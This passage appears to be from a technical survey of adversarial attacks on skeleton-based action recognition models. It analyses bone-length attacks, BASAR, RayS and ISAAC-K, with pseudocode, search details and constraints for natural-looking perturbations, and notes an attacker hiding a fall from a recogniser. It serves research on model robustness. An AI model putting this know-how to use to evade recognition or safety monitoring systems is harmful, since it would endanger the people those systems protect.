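An attacker can also shrink the budget by changing bone lengths instead of individual coordinates. The attack in *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* gives each bone one scale factor for the whole recording. This leaves 24 numbers to choose for an NTU skeleton and 30 for one from the motion-capture dataset HDM05. ISAAC-K has 3,456 coordinates to choose in a 64-frame NTU sequence, 144 times as many as the bone-length attack has for an NTU skeleton.

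The attack rebuilds the skeleton outwards from the base of the spine, which stays fixed. If joint i is the parent of joint j, the new position of joint j in frame t is

q̃_j(t) = β_ij · (q_j(t) − q_i(t)) + q̃_i(t)

Here q is an original position, q̃ is a new position and β_ij is the scale factor for the bone between the two joints. The bone keeps its direction, so the joint angles do not change. Suppose an arm hangs straight down, with a 30-centimetre upper arm and a 25-centimetre forearm. Lengthening both bones by 10% lowers the elbow by 3 centimetres and the wrist by 5.5, because the wrist moves with the elbow. The attack can therefore move every joint except the base of the spine by choosing only a few scale factors. It perturbs more joints than ISAAC-K.

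A distance limit of 0.1 allows each bone to become up to 10% longer or shorter. The attack is white-box, so it has no query budget in ISAAC-K's sense. At each step, it changes every bone's scale factor by 0.01 in the direction that increases the model's error, then brings any factor that has passed the limit back within it. It stops when the predicted label changes or after 50 steps.

Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto attacked only recordings that the model had classified correctly. Against ST-GCN on NTU 60, the success rate was just over 10% with a 10% limit on changes to bone length, over 20% with a 20% limit and over 50% with a 50% limit. On HDM05 it was over 70% with a 10% limit and over 90% with a 20% limit. The NTU rates are lower than those of other attacks, which they attribute to the small number of parameters. That does not explain why the attack did so much better on HDM05. One possible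 reason is that HDM05 has only five performers, so a model trained on it has seen few different body proportions.

Which bones the attack changed mattered more than how many. The next table gives its success rates against ST-GCN on HDM05 when it could change only some bones.

| Bones changed | 10% limit | 20% limit | 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 34.1% | 67.2% | 75.8% |
| Shoulders, wrists and hands together | 14.4% | 39.0% | 59.6% |
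| Torso | 12.6% | 28.9% | 40.7% |
| Shoulders | 9.3% | 25.1% | 41.4% |
| Wrists | 2.4% | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Head | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Feet | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Hands | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Changing the bones in the shoulders, wrists and hands worked less well at every limit than changing those in the legs, even though the legs have fewer bones. This is partly because a percentage limit allows a long bone to change by more centimetres than a short one. Two attacks with the same number of parameters and the same percentage limit can therefore move the body by very different amounts.

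Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto also tested continuing the attack after the label changes. With a 10% limit on HDM05, ST-GCN's average confidence in the wrong label was 51.3% when the attack stopped at the first wrong label and 74.6% when it used all 50 steps. The longer attack also changed the skeleton more visibly. Using as little of the distance budget as possible leaves the wrong label less secure, since a small later disturbance could restore the correct one. A hard-label attacker cannot see the model's confidence and so cannot tell how secure the wrong label is.

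The same work tested adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Training with bone-length changes of up to 10% on HDM05 made both ST-GCN and a second network, SGN, harder to attack. It also raised ST-GCN's accuracy on unaltered recordings from 86.1% to 89.8%, although adversarial training usually lowers such accuracy. Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto suggest that when an attack has so few parameters, its adversarial examples resemble the varied copies that developers often add to training data.

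Only ST-GCN gained accuracy, while SGN's fell slightly, from 96.1% to 95.5%. SGN's standard training already included randomly rotated skeletons, but ST-GCN's did not. When Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto added random rotations to ST-GCN's training without adversarial examples, its accuracy also rose to 89.8%, and the attack's success rate at the 10% limit fell by about 20 percentage points. ST-GCN may therefore have gained accuracy simply from more varied training data, which SGN already had.

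## Searching for a perturbation when only the label is visible

Once the key joints and the budget are fixed, the attacker still has to decide which way to move each joint. A hard-label attacker has neither gradients nor scores to guide this choice. Suppose moving an elbow by two centimetres cuts the victim model's confidence in "falling" from 95% to 55%. The label is still "falling", so the attacker cannot tell this query from one that had no effect.

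The label changes only at the decision boundary, which separates correctly classified sequences from misclassified ones. Hard-label attacks therefore measure distance to this boundary instead of confidence. The attacker finds how far the joints must move in a given direction before the label changes, and prefers directions in which that distance is short. Each measurement takes several queries, so an efficient attack has to choose its directions well and avoid unnecessary measurements.

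### BASAR's search

BASAR starts with a sequence that already has a wrong label, on the far side of the decision boundary, and moves it towards the original. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced this approach for images as the Boundary Attack.

Suppose the original recording x shows someone drinking. BASAR picks a random recording with a different label, such as a kick. This counts as misclassified but looks nothing like drinking, so the search moves it towards x in small steps and keeps only versions that still have a wrong label. Each round has two main steps. Diao and colleagues call the first random exploration. If x′ is the current version, the step is

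x̃ = x′ + WΔ, where Δ = R − (Rᵀd)d and d = (x − x′) / ‖x − x′‖

Here d points from the current version to the original, and R is a random vector whose length is a fraction λ of the distance between them. Subtracting (Rᵀd)d removes the part of R that points towards or away from the original, which leaves a sideways step. W holds the hand-set joint weights.

The second step, aimed probing, moves straight towards the original by a fraction β of the remaining distance:

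x̃ = x′ + β(x − x′)

Suppose a sequence had only two coordinates, with the original at (0, 0) and the current version at (10, 0). With equal weights and λ = 0.1, R has length 1 and might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing its component along d leaves (0, 0.8), so the sideways step leads to (10, 0.8). If the label there is still wrong, aimed probing with β = 0.1 moves to (9, 0.72). The distance to the original has fallen from 10 to about 9.03 after two queries.

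If a step restores the correct label, the attacker discards it, reduces λ or β and tries again. After a successful step, the attacker increases that value. The attacker needs the sideways steps because the boundary may be closer to the original at some point other than where the straight line from the kick to the drink crosses it. After both steps, BASAR adjusts the poses to make them physically possible.

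The search takes many queries, partly because the sideways directions are random. In a recording with thousands of coordinates, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given useful one, so each step helps only a little. Failed steps also use queries. Brendel and colleagues adjust the step size so that about half of the sideways steps fail, because a much higher success rate would mean the steps were too small. The steps towards the original also have to shrink as the search gets closer to it. On the image network ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image to converge, although far fewer were enough to make the change almost invisible.

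BASAR needs fewer queries, but still thousands. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, report an average of 7,337 queries per untargeted attack on ST-GCN with NTU 60, and 14,640 on MS-G3D, another graph network. Attacks on SGN took only 623, but the search soon stopped making progress and left larger perturbations. BASAR took only tens or hundreds of queries in Cao and colleagues' tests, probably because they counted an attack as finished once it was within the distance limit, whereas BASAR normally keeps reducing the distance.

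### RayS and the choice of signs

ISAAC-K searches outwards from the original instead. Its search is based on RayS, short for "ray searching", which Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, designed for images. A direction d in RayS gives every coordinate a value of plus one or minus one. All coordinates therefore move by the same amount, and the attacker chooses only the signs. The aim is to find the signs with the shortest distance to the boundary:

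minimise g(d) over d ∈ {−1, 1}ⁿ, where g(d) = min{ r > 0 : f(x + r · d/‖d‖₂) ≠ y }

Here n is the number of coordinates, f is the victim model and y is the correct label. Dividing d by its l2 length makes r the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

Moon, An and Song (2019) argue for using only signs in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*. Over a short distance, a model's error changes almost linearly with each coordinate. An l-infinity limit lets each coordinate move independently, so the error grows most when every coordinate moves as far as it can in its harmful direction. Moon and colleagues also ran a standard white-box attack on an image network and found that most of the resulting pixel changes were at the limit.

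Their limit in that test was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. ISAAC-K's limit of 0.4 would be 13 times as large on the same scale, and a linear approximation is less accurate farther from the original input. Cao and colleagues cite the image results but do not test whether the best perturbations of skeletons also lie at corners.

RayS finds the distance along a direction by binary search. It queries the midpoint of a range, keeps the outer half if the label is still correct and the inner half if it is wrong, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

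RayS skips this search for most directions. It first queries each new direction once, at the shortest distance to the boundary found so far. If the label there is still correct, RayS rejects the direction, because the boundary appears to be farther away than in the current best direction. Chen and Gu call this the fast check. It could occasionally reject a good direction, since a ray might enter a region with a wrong label and leave it before reaching the checked distance.

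RayS also saves queries by reversing the signs of whole blocks of coordinates. It starts with all the coordinates in one block, then tries halves, quarters and so on. The example below has four coordinates and a recogniser whose score for the correct action starts at 4. The label changes when the score reaches zero. Moving each of the first three coordinates one unit in the positive direction lowers the score by 4, 1 and 1 respectively. Moving the fourth the same way raises the score by 2, so it should move in the negative direction.

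| Signs tried | Fall in score per unit moved | Distance needed per coordinate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 4 | 1.00 | Starting direction |
| − − − − | −4 | Never reaches zero | Rejected |
| − − + + | −6 | Never reaches zero | Rejected |
| + + − − | 6 | 0.67 | Kept |
| − + − − | −2 | Never reaches zero | Rejected |
| + − − − | 4 | 1.00 | Rejected |
| + + + − | 8 | 0.50 | Kept |
| + + + + | 4 | 1.00 | Rejected |

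The attacker sees only the labels, not the scores in the second column. Reversing the second half helped overall but gave the third coordinate the wrong sign. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this gain cancellation in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. Gain cancellation slows the search whenever a block mixes coordinates that should move in opposite directions.

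On images, RayS was far more effective than earlier hard-label attacks under an l-infinity limit. Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 images on ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. RayS succeeded on 99.8% of them, in 574 queries on average, while the best of the three other attacks succeeded on 36%.

Before ISAAC-K, Diao and colleagues (2022) had already applied RayS to skeletons, treating whole recordings as images and using the same number of queries as BASAR. On NTU 60, with a limit of 0.05, untargeted attacks succeeded on 99.9% of recordings against ST-GCN and 95.9% against SGN. Cao and colleagues added the restriction to key joints and the constraints that keep the movement natural, and showed that a few dozen queries are often enough.

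### The search in ISAAC-K

ISAAC-K solves the same problem with a mask M, which is one for the coordinates of key joints and zero for the rest:

minimise g_res(M ⊙ d) over d ∈ {−1, 1}^(ρn)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and ρ is the joint sparsity. The function g_res is the same distance as before, except that an operator Θ adjusts the skeleton before every query to limit changes in bone length and sudden changes between frames.

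A recording of 100 frames with 25 three-dimensional joints has 7,500 coordinates. Masking all but 18 joints leaves 5,400. The masked direction has an l2 length of √5,400, or about 73.5, so a perturbation of length r moves each of these coordinates by r/73.5. The limit of 0.4 per coordinate therefore corresponds to an r of about 29.4 before Θ's adjustments, compared with about 34.6 if all 25 joints moved.

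In outline, the untargeted search runs as follows:

```
Input: recording x, correct label y, key-joint mask M
(apply Θ to the skeleton before every query)

d ← +1 for every coordinate of a key joint
r ← distance to the boundary along d          [binary search]

for s = 0, 1, 2, ...
    divide the signs in d into 2^s blocks
    for each block:
        if the largest change is within 0.4: stop (success)
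        if the query limit is reached: stop (failure)
        d′ ← d with the signs in this block reversed
        query the model at distance r along d′    [fast check]
        if the label is no longer y:
            r ← distance along d′, between 0 and r  [binary search]
            d ← d′
```

Chen and Gu's printed listing of RayS appears to swap the two outcomes of the binary search. If the model still classifies the midpoint correctly, the boundary is farther out, so the lower end of the range should move up.

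### What a few dozen queries can change

Untargeted attacks with ISAAC-K succeed after 17 to 75 queries on average, enough for only the first few rounds of blocks. The next table shows the block size in each round for the 100-frame example. It counts one fast check per block and leaves out the binary searches.

| Round (s) | Blocks | Coordinates per block | Frames per block | Total fast checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
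| 0 | 1 | 5,400 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,700 | 50 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,350 | 25 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 675 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | about 338 | 6.3 | 31 |
| 5 | 32 | about 169 | 3.1 | 63 |
| 6 | 64 | about 84 | 1.6 | 127 |
| 7 | 128 | about 42 | 0.8 | 255 |

The frame counts assume the coordinates are listed frame by frame, as Cao and colleagues' description of the blocks implies. Blocks become shorter than a frame only in round 7, after at least 127 queries. Before that, the key joints in a frame nearly always share one sign, except where a block ends partway through the frame.

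A typical successful attack therefore seems to be simpler than "perturbing key joints" suggests. Before the constraints are applied, the 18 key joints shift together by the same amount, in one direction for some stretches of the recording and in the opposite direction for others, while the other seven joints keep their original positions. The search mostly determines when the group shifts each way, and hardly ever how one key joint moves relative to another. This follows from the published algorithm, but Cao and colleagues do not report the directions their attacks found.

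It also suggests that the starting direction may matter more than the smaller search space in explaining why ISAAC-K beats the version that moves every joint. Shifting all 25 joints by the same amount moves the whole body without changing its pose, whereas shifting 18 of them distorts the pose immediately. Shifting randomly chosen joints would distort it too, which fits the finding that attacks on random joints often succeed. Cao and colleagues credit the smaller search space, which has 5,400 signs to choose instead of 7,500. But both versions have the same number of blocks in each early round, so the smaller space can explain little of an advantage that appears within a few dozen queries.

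Chen and Gu prove that the simplest version of RayS, which reverses one sign at a time, eventually reaches a direction that no single reversal can improve. That direction may not be the best one, since reversing two signs together might still help. The guarantee also has little bearing on ISAAC-K, because testing 5,400 signs once each would exceed its cap of 2,000 queries.

A coarse search can succeed because an attacker does not need the correct sign for every coordinate of the gradient. Liu and colleagues show that, with enough queries, searches like RayS approach the signs of the true gradient. They also cite evidence from images that getting the signs right for the 20–30% of coordinates with the largest gradients is enough for attack success rates above 70%.

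Later work on images suggests two ways to reduce the number of queries further. *ADBA* (2024) compares pairs of directions at an approximate distance instead of measuring each distance precisely. Liu and colleagues replace the all-plus starting direction with one based on patterns in the image, which takes no queries. An attacker using ISAAC-K already has a surrogate model and could start from the signs of its gradients, though the attack would then depend more on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim model.

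### Does the l-infinity ball contain stronger attacks?

Cao and colleagues expect attacks to be stronger under an l-infinity limit than under an l2 limit of the same radius, because the l-infinity limit allows every perturbation that the l2 limit does, and more. Much of the extra strength comes from letting the joints move farther, so a fair comparison would match the attacks on something other than radius, such as how noticeable the perturbations are to viewers.

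The argument also applies to the whole l-infinity ball, while RayS searches only the directions of its corners. An l2 attack might move one wrist by 0.4 and leave everything else alone. That perturbation lies inside the ball, but RayS cannot produce it because RayS moves every permitted coordinate by the same amount. ISAAC-K may therefore be unable to find the strongest perturbation in the ball.

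### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, so the starting direction matters much more. Moving all the key joints in the positive direction may never produce the label "drinking", however far they move. Reversing blocks of signs may not produce it either, which leaves the search with no distance to shorten. In Diao and colleagues' 2022 tests, RayS failed at targeted attacks.

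Cao and colleagues address this by starting from a recording x_t of the target action. The initial signs are M ⊙ sgn(x_t − x), so each key joint moves towards its position in the target recording. If a wrist has a height of 0.5 in the original and 0.9 in the target, the sign for its vertical coordinate is positive. The initial value of r is the distance to the boundary along the full difference x_t − x, so the attacker does not have to start the search from infinity.

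Keeping only the signs discards how far each joint has to move. A wrist that must rise by 0.4 and a shoulder that must rise by 0.01 move by the same amount, and joints outside the mask do not move at all. The search can therefore miss the target action even though it starts in roughly the right direction.

Cao and colleagues tested targeted attacks on two-dimensional skeletons with five graph networks. They started BASAR from a randomly chosen recording of the target action. The table shows the success rates.

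| Victim model | NTU 60: BASAR | NTU 60: ISAAC-K | NTU 120: BASAR | NTU 120: ISAAC-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-AAGCN | 9% | 21% | 8% | 26% |
| CTR-GCN | 9% | 23% | 17% | 26% |
| MS-G3D | 6% | 19% | 9% | 26% |
| ST-GCN | 6% | 24% | 11% | 31% |
| ST-GCN++ | 30% | 22% | 5% | 23% |

ISAAC-K did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but it failed on at least 69% of recordings in every test. Its untargeted attacks on the same five models nearly always succeeded.

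Judging by the query counts, the search itself seems to add little to these results. In seven of the ten tests, ISAAC-K's successful attacks took between 14.6 and 15.2 queries on average. This similarity across models would make sense if nearly all the successes came from the first binary search, which takes about the same number of queries each time. If so, an attack that did not succeed almost immediately rarely succeeded at all, even with nearly 2,000 queries left. Trying several target recordings might then be a better use of the remaining queries than reversing more signs, though Cao and colleagues do not test this.

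BASAR's success rates of 5% to 30% in these tests look inconsistent with the 100% that Diao and colleagues report for every targeted attack. Cao and colleagues explain the gap by saying that BASAR could originally replace the starting recording until it found a suitable one, but Diao and colleagues describe picking the recording at random. A simpler explanation suffices: BASAR starts with a recording that already has the target label and accepts only steps that keep that label. Without a distance limit, the attack cannot fail, even if the final sequence still looks like the target action. *QCLR* (2026), a study of defences, also notes that BASAR has a 100% success rate "by design" and judges the attack by how much it distorts the skeleton.

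A success rate doesn't measure how much an attack distorts the skeleton. Diao and colleagues found that the original Boundary Attack also succeeded every time on skeletons. But in untargeted attacks on ST-GCN with NTU 60, it changed bone lengths by an average of 235%, and the result no longer looked like a skeleton. BASAR's distortions were much smaller, but they grew when the attack was targeted. On the same model and dataset, its average joint deviation rose from 0.08 to 0.37.

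The cap of 2,000 queries puts BASAR at a further disadvantage in Cao and colleagues' comparison. In Diao and colleagues' 2022 tests, its targeted attacks on ST-GCN with NTU 60 took 15,724 queries on average, nearly eight times the cap. The comparison therefore shows that ISAAC-K does better when queries are scarce, but not which attack would do better with 20,000.

An attacker hiding a fall needs the model to output any label that raises no alarm, such as "drinking" or "waving" but not "staggering". Brendel and colleagues point out that the Boundary Attack works with any definition of success that the attacker can check from the model's output, and the same is true of RayS. The attacker could therefore accept any label outside a list of alarming ones. This should be harder than an untargeted attack and easier than a targeted one, but neither Diao and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues measure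 how often it would succeed.

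## Constraints within a frame and between frames

A perturbation can change the label the victim model assigns and still fail as an attack if bones visibly stretch or joints twitch. Wang and colleagues object to sparse attacks on both grounds, and Diao and colleagues designed BASAR to move every joint for the same reason. Both groups expect coordinated changes to all joints to be less noticeable than changes to a few.

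The evidence in both papers comes from dense attacks. Wang and colleagues found that viewers preferred SMART's perturbations to those of an attack that only kept joint displacements small, even though SMART's were generally larger. Size is therefore a poor guide to visibility, but this doesn't mean that a sparse perturbation has to be visible. SMART's perturbations were also less coordinated than the argument implies. Only a few pairs of joints tended to move together, and the largest changes were to joints that were already moving fast.

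Before every query, ISAAC-K limits how much each bone's length can change and corrects some sudden reversals between frames.

### Limiting bone length

ISAAC-K treats the skeleton as a tree with its root at the upper spine. It works outwards from there, so it settles the position of the shoulder before the elbow and the elbow before the wrist. For each joint i with parent joint p, Cao and colleagues set the new position to

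x_i′ ← x_p′ + u · clip(‖x_i′ − x_p′‖₂, 0.9B, 1.1B)

Here B is the bone's original length in that frame, and u is the direction from the perturbed parent to the perturbed joint. The clip function keeps a length between 0.9B and 1.1B and replaces any other length with the nearer limit.

If the search moves the elbow and stretches an upper arm from 0.30 to 0.36, the length exceeds the permitted range of 0.27 to 0.33. ISAAC-K then pulls the elbow back towards the shoulder until the length is 0.33, keeping the bone's new direction. If the shoulder stayed still and the elbow moved straight outwards, this correction halves the elbow's shift from 0.06 to 0.03.

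Cao and colleagues took the 10% bone-length tolerance from *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, but it is looser in ISAAC-K, which clips each frame separately instead of scaling a bone by the same factor throughout the recording. This rule alone would allow a 30-centimetre bone to measure 33 centimetres in one frame and 27 in the next.

The limit is also much stricter along a bone than across it. For example, a straight arm might have a 30-centimetre upper arm and a 25-centimetre forearm, with only the elbow allowed to move. If both bones had to keep their exact lengths, the elbow could not move. With a 10% tolerance, it can move 11 centimetres sideways, because this lengthens the upper arm by only 7% and the forearm by 9%. If it moves towards the crook of the arm, the elbow bends about 44 degrees the wrong way, which is impossible for a human but would pass the length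 check.

### Joints the attacker did not choose

The bone-length step can also move joints outside the chosen set. Suppose the elbow is a key joint but the wrist and hand are not, and the arm hangs straight down, with a 25-centimetre forearm and 8 centimetres between wrist and hand. If the attack raises the elbow by 10 centimetres, the forearm becomes 35 centimetres long. Its limit is 27.5, so the step raises the wrist by 7.5 centimetres. The wrist is then 15.5 centimetres from the hand, and the limit is 8.8, so the step raises the hand by 6.7 centimetres. If the attack moved the elbow 10 centimetres sideways instead, the forearm would grow to only about 27 centimetres, and the wrist and hand would not move.

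Cao and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but it follows from their formulas, which apply the key-joint mask only before the bone-length step. An implementation could return the unselected joints to their original positions, but some bone lengths would then exceed the 10% limit. ISAAC-K therefore cannot always both keep unselected joints still and keep bone lengths within the limit. The figure of 18 joints out of 25 is best understood as the number of joints the search controls.

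The extent of the problem depends on where the unselected joints are. In the early rounds of the search, the key joints mostly shift together, so bones between them keep their length and only bones that link a key joint to an unselected one change length. If the seven unselected joints make up the whole right leg and the left leg below the hip, there are only two such bones. The effect can still spread down both legs, as it did from the wrist to the hand.

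An attacker could avoid this by selecting whole limbs. For example, Liu, Akhtar and Mian perturbed only the eight leg joints in CIASA's localised mode. Every joint further out along a leg is already in the set, so correcting a bone cannot displace joints outside the set. Grad-CAM ranks joints individually, so it may select a joint without those further out. An attacker using ISAAC-K could add the missing joints, but the attack would then be less sparse.

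### Keeping the pose possible

CIASA corrects bone lengths more strictly than ISAAC-K. After each attack step, it works outwards from the root and restores every bone to its exact original length. When it shifts a joint, it shifts every joint beyond it by the same amount. If it pulls a wrist in by three centimetres, the hand, hand tip and thumb also move three centimetres, so the hand keeps its shape. ISAAC-K moves each of those joints only as far as its own length limit requires, which can distort the hand.

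Correct bone lengths do not guarantee a natural pose, so Liu, Akhtar and Mian also used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell perturbed skeletons from real ones, while the attack learns to produce skeletons that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator's input is a table of the cosines of the angles between pairs of major bones, excluding fingers and toes, which would mostly add noise. An elbow that bends the wrong way might pass a length check but should produce unusual angles.

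Liu, Akhtar and Mian illustrate the difference with an attack that changed the predicted action from "drink water" to "jump up" by moving only the legs. Without spatial constraints, the bones had arbitrary lengths and the poses were unrealistic. Correcting only the lengths made them more consistent, but the poses still looked unnatural. Adding the GAN made the poses realistic. All three versions fooled ST-GCN. This is a single example, but it suggests that ISAAC-K could also produce unnatural poses, because it limits bone lengths but not angles.

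The localised mode also shows that a constrained attack can succeed with few joints. Liu, Akhtar and Mian divided the skeleton into four regions with roughly equal numbers of joints and attacked each one separately, with a distance limit of 0.04. On NTU 60's cross-subject test, between 61% and 93% of attacks produced the target label, which was the one with the model's lowest predicted probability. These attacks were far sparser than ISAAC-K but used the victim model's gradients.

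CIASA can also give each joint its own distance limit. In one attack on the legs, the limits were 0.01 for the hips, 0.05 for the knees, 0.15 for the ankles and 0.25 for the feet, because joints further down the leg normally move more. ISAAC-K applies the same limit of 0.4 to hips and feet.

BASAR goes further than CIASA by enforcing explicit limits on joint angles. After each round of its search, it projects the skeleton onto the set of possible human poses:

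1. It converts the joint positions into joint angles on a skeleton with the original bone lengths. This technique, called inverse kinematics, preserves the lengths automatically.
2. It looks for angles within human limits that stay close to the perturbed movement in both angle and angular acceleration.
3. It converts the angles back into joint positions.

If the projection restores the correct label, BASAR returns to the unprojected skeleton, which still has a wrong label, and moves only part of the way towards the projected one. The result keeps its wrong label but may break the limits on length or angle.

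Diao and colleagues count a recording as on-manifold only if every frame stays within both limits. The table gives the percentage of on-manifold results, with the percentage for the same attack without projection in brackets.

| Victim model | HDM05, untargeted | HDM05, targeted | NTU 60, untargeted | NTU 60, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.55 (0.00) | 56.98 (0.00) | 4.68 (1.82) | 0.63 (0.16) |
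| MS-G3D | 0.13 (0.00) | 1.64 (0.00) | 0.86 (0.57) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| SGN | 60.52 (0.00) | 20.96 (0.00) | 28.95 (4.55) | 2.63 (0.00) |

Diao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are common. This holds for ST-GCN and SGN on HDM05, but hardly at all for ST-GCN on NTU 60 or for MS-G3D on either dataset. The NTU 60 figures matter more for ISAAC-K, because its published results all come from Kinect data, like NTU 60.

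Most frames may have been possible despite the low NTU rates. If each recording had 100 frames and each frame had an independent 97% chance of passing, only about 5% of recordings would pass in full. Noise may also lower the rates, since a Kinect skeleton can break the angle limits before any attack. Diao and colleagues say the reason for the differences between datasets is hard to identify.

An attack can still be noticeable when the poses it produces are possible. SGN had a higher on-manifold rate than ST-GCN on NTU 60, but fooling it took larger changes. Diao and colleagues found that the on-manifold samples for SGN looked natural on their own but would probably be noticed in a side-by-side comparison with the original. Projection can also move the joints further from the original. For ST-GCN on HDM05, it cut the average change in bone length from 0.66% to zero but raised the average joint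 deviation from 0.10 to 0.13.

Cao and colleagues do not report an on-manifold rate for ISAAC-K. It would probably be low by BASAR's standard, which requires exact bone lengths as well as possible joint angles. They attribute BASAR's weaker results partly to its search, which often stalls under the constraints of the human body. If angle limits were added to ISAAC-K, checking them would use no queries, since an attacker can check a pose without the victim model. But correcting the pose could undo the change of label, and the search would then need more queries to find another direction.

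### Flicker between frames

Jitter depends on how a perturbation changes over time. If an attack shifts a wrist by the same amount in every frame, the wrist's velocity and acceleration don't change. The next table shows how much acceleration different one-centimetre shifts add to a 64-frame recording at 30 frames per second.

| Shift of the wrist along one axis | Frames altered | Largest added acceleration |
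|---|---|---|
| +1 cm throughout | 64 | 0 m/s² |
| +1 cm from frame 33 onwards | 32 | 9 m/s² |
| +1 cm, then −1 cm from frame 33 onwards | 64 | 18 m/s² |
| +1 cm in a single frame | 1 | 18 m/s² |
| Alternately +1 cm and −1 cm | 64 | 36 m/s² |

Moving only some joints therefore does not have to cause jitter. A steady shift of one wrist causes none, while shifting all 25 joints in directions that keep changing would make the whole body shake. This weakens the objection to sparse attacks, at least when they move the same joints throughout.

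ISAAC-K can still cause jitter because its search, based on RayS, reverses the signs of blocks of coordinates. The coordinates are in one list, frame after frame, so a block can start in the middle of one frame and end in the middle of the next. In the example below, each frame has four joints with one coordinate each. All the signs were positive until the search reversed a block containing the wrist and hand in frame 1 and the head and elbow in frame 2.

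| Frame | Head | Elbow | Wrist | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | − |
| 2 | − | − | + | + |
| 3 | + | + | + | + |

Every joint changes direction between frames 1 and 2, and the head and elbow change back in frame 3, so the body would flicker on screen. This problem does not arise in an image, where the same block would only cover the end of one row of pixels and the start of the next.

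Cao and colleagues measure the agreement between neighbouring frames with a score they call temporal directional consistency (TDC). If δ_k is the perturbation in frame k, the score is

TDC_k = ½ · cos(δ_{k−1}, δ_k) + ½

The cosine compares the directions of the two perturbations across all joints. The score is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are exactly opposite. ISAAC-K turns the score into a weight and uses it to blend the previous frame's perturbation into the current one:

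λ_k = exp(−10 · TDC_k)

δ_k ← λ_k · δ_{k−1} + (1 − λ_k) · δ_k

A weight of 1 replaces the current perturbation with the previous one, and a weight of 0 leaves it unchanged. In RayS, every key coordinate moves by the same amount, so before the bone-length step the score is the share of key coordinates that keep their sign.

| Score | Key coordinates that reverse | Weight of the previous frame |
|---|---|---|
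| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.00005 |

The weight falls so quickly that ISAAC-K corrects only nearly complete reversals. With 18 key joints, each frame has 54 key coordinates, and at least 51 of them must reverse before the previous frame counts for more than the current one. If half reverse, the correction has almost no effect, and a joint that would have jumped 10 centimetres, from +5 to −5, still jumps 9.93.

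In the example with four joints, frames 1 and 2 are exact opposites, so the correction gives frame 2 the signs of frame 1. Frame 3 then differs from frame 2 in half of its signs, which is too few for a noticeable correction. The wrist and hand still jump, but one frame later. The correction reduces the reversals from six to two, so some flicker remains.

Blocks as short as one frame appear only late in the search, after more queries than most successful attacks need, but partial reversals can happen much earlier. In a 100-frame recording, the third round of halving produces blocks of 12.5 frames. Reversing the first block changes the direction of half the key coordinates in the middle of frame 13 and the other half at the start of frame 14. Both scores are 0.5, so ISAAC-K hardly changes either jump.

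Suppose the search makes the perturbations in frames 51 to 100 the exact opposites of those in frames 1 to 50. ISAAC-K then gives frame 51 the perturbation of frame 50. If it compares frame 52 with the corrected frame 51, it changes frame 52 too, and so on for every later frame. The reversal disappears, and the attacker uses a query on a skeleton they have already tested. If ISAAC-K instead compares frame 52 with the uncorrected frame 51, the reversal happens one frame late. The formulas fit either reading. In practice, the bone-length step would probably make the two directions not quite opposite. Under the first reading, the perturbation would then shrink over a few frames before changing direction, which would look smoother.

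A constant smaller than 10 would correct partial reversals more strongly, but it would also cancel more of the changes that the search tests. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.5 would give the previous frame a weight of 0.37 instead of 0.007. Cao and colleagues set the constant to 10 and do not report results for other values. They show an example of flicker without the temporal constraint, but they do not measure how much either constraint contributes.

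The results suggest that a sparse attack does not have to disturb the movement more than a dense one. On three-dimensional NTU 60 skeletons, ISAAC-K changed joint acceleration less than BASAR did for seven of the eight victim models. The exception was SkateFormer, where the change was 6.25 for ISAAC-K and 3.39 for BASAR. However, this measure averages over all joints and frames, so a brief but obvious twitch can have little effect on it.

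### Preserving the movement

CIASA and SMART target acceleration directly, which would also penalise the partial reversals that ISAAC-K misses. CIASA adds the acceleration of the perturbed joints to the quantity it minimises. Acceleration at frame t is the position in the next frame plus the position in the previous frame, minus twice the current position. Liu, Akhtar and Mian show that joints move more smoothly with this term than without it.

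Wang and colleagues object that reducing acceleration dampens energetic movements such as jumping, so SMART penalises the difference between the perturbed and original accelerations. If an attack softens a hard landing from a jump, CIASA's penalty falls, but SMART's penalty rises because the landing no longer matches the recording.

SMART's full penalty for visible changes is a weighted sum of squared differences from the original in bone lengths (70%), joint positions (18%) and accelerations (12%). Wang and colleagues also tried higher derivatives of position, up to the fourth. The fourth gave only a small improvement, and including several consecutive derivatives constrained the attack too much.

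All of these terms are penalties, so the attack can stretch a bone slightly if that helps enough to change the label. ISAAC-K's length limit is fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues criticise CIASA's similar fixed limit on how far joints may move, because it needs tuning for each dataset.

Viewers' preferences suggest that bone length is the less important of the two symptoms. Viewers found the full version of SMART most natural, followed by the version that matched only positions and accelerations, then the one that matched only positions. The version that matched positions and bone lengths came last. These attacks were dense, so the order might differ for sparse ones, where bones next to unselected joints are under more strain. Still, the ranking suggests that ISAAC-K's temporal constraint matters more than its length limit, even though the temporal constraint is weaker.

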